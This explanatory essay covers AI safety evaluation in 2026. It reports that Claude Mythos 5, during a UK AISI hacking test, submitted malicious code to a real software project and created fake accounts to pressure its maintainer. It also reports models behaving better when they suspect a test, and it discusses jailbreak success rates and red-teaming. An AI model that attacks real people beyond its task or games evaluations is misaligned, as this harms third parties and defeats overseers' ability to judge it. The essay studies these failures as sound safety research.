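On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, noticed unusual data transfers from its systems during a test of hacking ability. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

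Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That is 21%, compared with 8% for all the models together. The other models would account for one case in 79 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in a simulation and asked the model directly about its limits (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results for models from other companies.

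A question-and-answer safety test would have missed this, because the model often gave the right answer. ETHICS, for example, measures whether a model recognises that something is wrong. The AISI results show that a model can recognise this and still carry out the harmful action during a long task.

AISI's test also differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. All the runs used the same challenge. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack someone while working for a customer.

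Mythos 5 also often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, so it might behave better if it believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for concluding it was in a simulation were invalid, and they still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures. The original incident supports their view, since the people in it were real.

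Good results raise a similar problem. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether training made the models safer or whether they behave better when they suspect a test.

Standard safety tests differ from ordinary conversations in their wording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, requests within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another, but only 0.057 to the real queries. This difference is partly intentional, since the benchmarks are supposed to resemble requests from attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether they do.

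### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which testers got a model to comply despite its safeguards. Researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are sound if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate is a valid estimate. They found that published studies often violate one or both of these conditions.

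One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. But the researchers collected 392 responses to each request when testing the new method and judged the most promising one, while they judged only a single response when testing the older method. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the new method could have looked much better even if each attempt was no more effective. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent ordinary requests 50 times each to an older model, Llama 2 7B, it complied at least once with 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best specialised method on the same model, though the two studies used different judges.

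The requests may not be harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. They classed seven as borderline and two as harmless. A model gets a worse safety score for answering even the harmless ones.

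The judge, usually another language model, can also favour one model over another. If α is the true share of harmful responses, the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the measured rates differ. These counts would produce their result:

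| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge catches | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Something similar has happened with real models. Researchers found that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. This rarely happened with other models.

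Companies also need to say what they counted. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in 4 of 328 cases (1.2%). Kaur points out that each case was a request to which Anthropic had sampled five responses. If a request counted when any of its responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful (0.2% to 1.2%). The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses, but Anthropic didn't report it.

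Even with identical methods, small tests can't reliably distinguish between models that rarely fail. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 requests per model. With 520 requests, the chance is 23%. In the opening example, the rival's model failed five times and the company's model never did. If the two were equally safe, five failures would still all come from the same model about 6% of the time.

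A question's phrasing can matter even more when testers ask about a model's preferences. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and human oversight, using five question formats. Only 12% of the variation between models was consistent across formats. The study measured stated preferences, not safety, and three models gave too few usable answers to include in the main analysis.

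One confirmed successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so developers can learn from it even if the attack success rate is meaningless.

### What a clean result excludes

Kaur's figures show how often an unsafe model would pass a test without a single failure:

| True harm rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
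| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 requests, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. At that rate, ten million similar requests would lead to 57,000 harmful responses.

Kaur uses these calculations to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 requests shifts the odds by about 14 to 1 towards the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by only 1.3 to 1.

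How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The evidence then has to shift the odds to 100 to 1 in favor of safe. If the model never fails, that takes 915 requests when the unsafe rate is 1%, but about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. A test with no failures could therefore be good evidence about insults, which are fairly common, but almost worthless as evidence about help with a weapon, which is much rarer.

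These figures are valid only if every request is an independent trial. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar requests, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose a team would get past an unsafe model's safeguards 90% of the time and a safe model's 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence when the unsafe rate is 0.1%. But if the team also gets past a safe model's safeguards 85% of the time, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A company can estimate the team's success rate against unsafe models by having it attack a model known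 to be unsafe. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

### A trial with 153 novices

Some AI models outperform experts on written biology tests, which has led to concern that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models helped people in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models without their usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

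Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's rate as 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between about 1.6% and 17%. AI is unlikely to have more than tripled the success rate, but it could have doubled it.

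Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

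The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests overstated how much the models of the time helped beginners. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But the trial doesn't show that AI is safe in this area. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of December 2026. In some ways, though, the task was easier than it would be in reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials.

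The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, was among the funders. It commented on the design but had no authority over it.

### Agreeing that risk is low for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many kinds of evidence in a written argument about the chance of catastrophe. One section considers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

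In October, METR, the nonprofit that publishes the time-horizon estimates, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

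If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, each new model needs a fresh assessment. A reader who knows only that Anthropic and METR both rated the risk as low would miss this distinction.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

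In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

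### Documented mistakes

There is little public evidence that misread AI metrics have led to bad decisions. The clearest case of harm is still the health programmes that treated past costs as a measure of need and so overlooked many Black patients. The known mistakes in assessments of advanced AI are smaller, and none of the following cases shows that a company released a dangerous model because of such a mistake.

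Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an internal survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and its wording, and said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion without other evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, so Anthropic's judgment of the risk was apparently correct even though it had misread the survey.

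In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth case. Anthropic found that case in August while preparing transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The original count of three was accurate for the transcripts Anthropic had searched, but too low for the tests as a whole.

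According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also revised its risk rating for existing chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. It had missed the gap in its earlier assessment. The new rating was still no worse than "low".

The short list of known mistakes doesn't show that mistakes are rare, because companies seldom publish their reasons for releasing a model and a bad decision may do no visible harm for years.

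### Where the commodity comparison fails

AI metrics have many of the same faults as commodity indexes. New tests and weights can change which model leads an intelligence index, much as the main commodity indexes differed because of how much energy they included. A developer who publishes the best of many Arena scores has an advantage like that of an index designer who already knows which commodities did well. Incident databases, like backfilled indexes, have histories that differ from what people saw at the time.

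Investors can check an index against their account statements, but nobody has a comparable record of how dangerous an AI model is. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify.

Some hazards can be assessed partly from real outcomes. Regulators can compare self-driving cars by crashes per mile, and Hong and colleagues directly measured what people achieved with AI. But their trial needed eight weeks and more than 150 participants, and the models it tested were out of date within months. For a rare catastrophe, waiting for a record of actual harm would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

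Developers can also train models to do well on a test, whereas oil doesn't change in response to how an index ranks it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, investors, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. When the simulated benchmarks became private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most of them but grew on a few. The researchers use the simulation to suggest hypotheses, so it doesn't show how often this happens in reality.

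### Deciding with imperfect metrics

Companies and governments often have to decide whether to release or restrict a model before good measurements exist. If they ignore every flawed metric, they will rely more on intuition or marketing. This is also part of the case for compute thresholds, which miss some capable models but can be applied before training starts.

A crude test can still help a regulator decide which models to examine. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 6 of them along with 18 of the 90 safe ones. A regulator with time to examine 24 models would find 6 dangerous ones by examining those flagged, but only 2.4 on average by choosing at random. The test would miss 4 dangerous models, so the regulator shouldn't treat the other 76 as safe.

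Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose a safe model is three times as likely as a dangerous one to pass each of three tests. If the tests' errors are independent and a model passes all three, even odds of safety become 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. But if a dangerous model that passes one test always passes the others, because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, the second and third tests add nothing and the probability of safety is only 75%.

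It therefore helps to combine methods with different weaknesses. A fixed benchmark can measure common failures cheaply, while skilled attackers can look for rare ones. Trials with people can show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, and monitoring can catch behaviour that no test included. The metric should also match the hazard. For example, the separate estimate of how far open models lag in cybersecurity is suited to judging the risk of hacking.

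Companies could make their results easier to combine by publishing more of the underlying counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.
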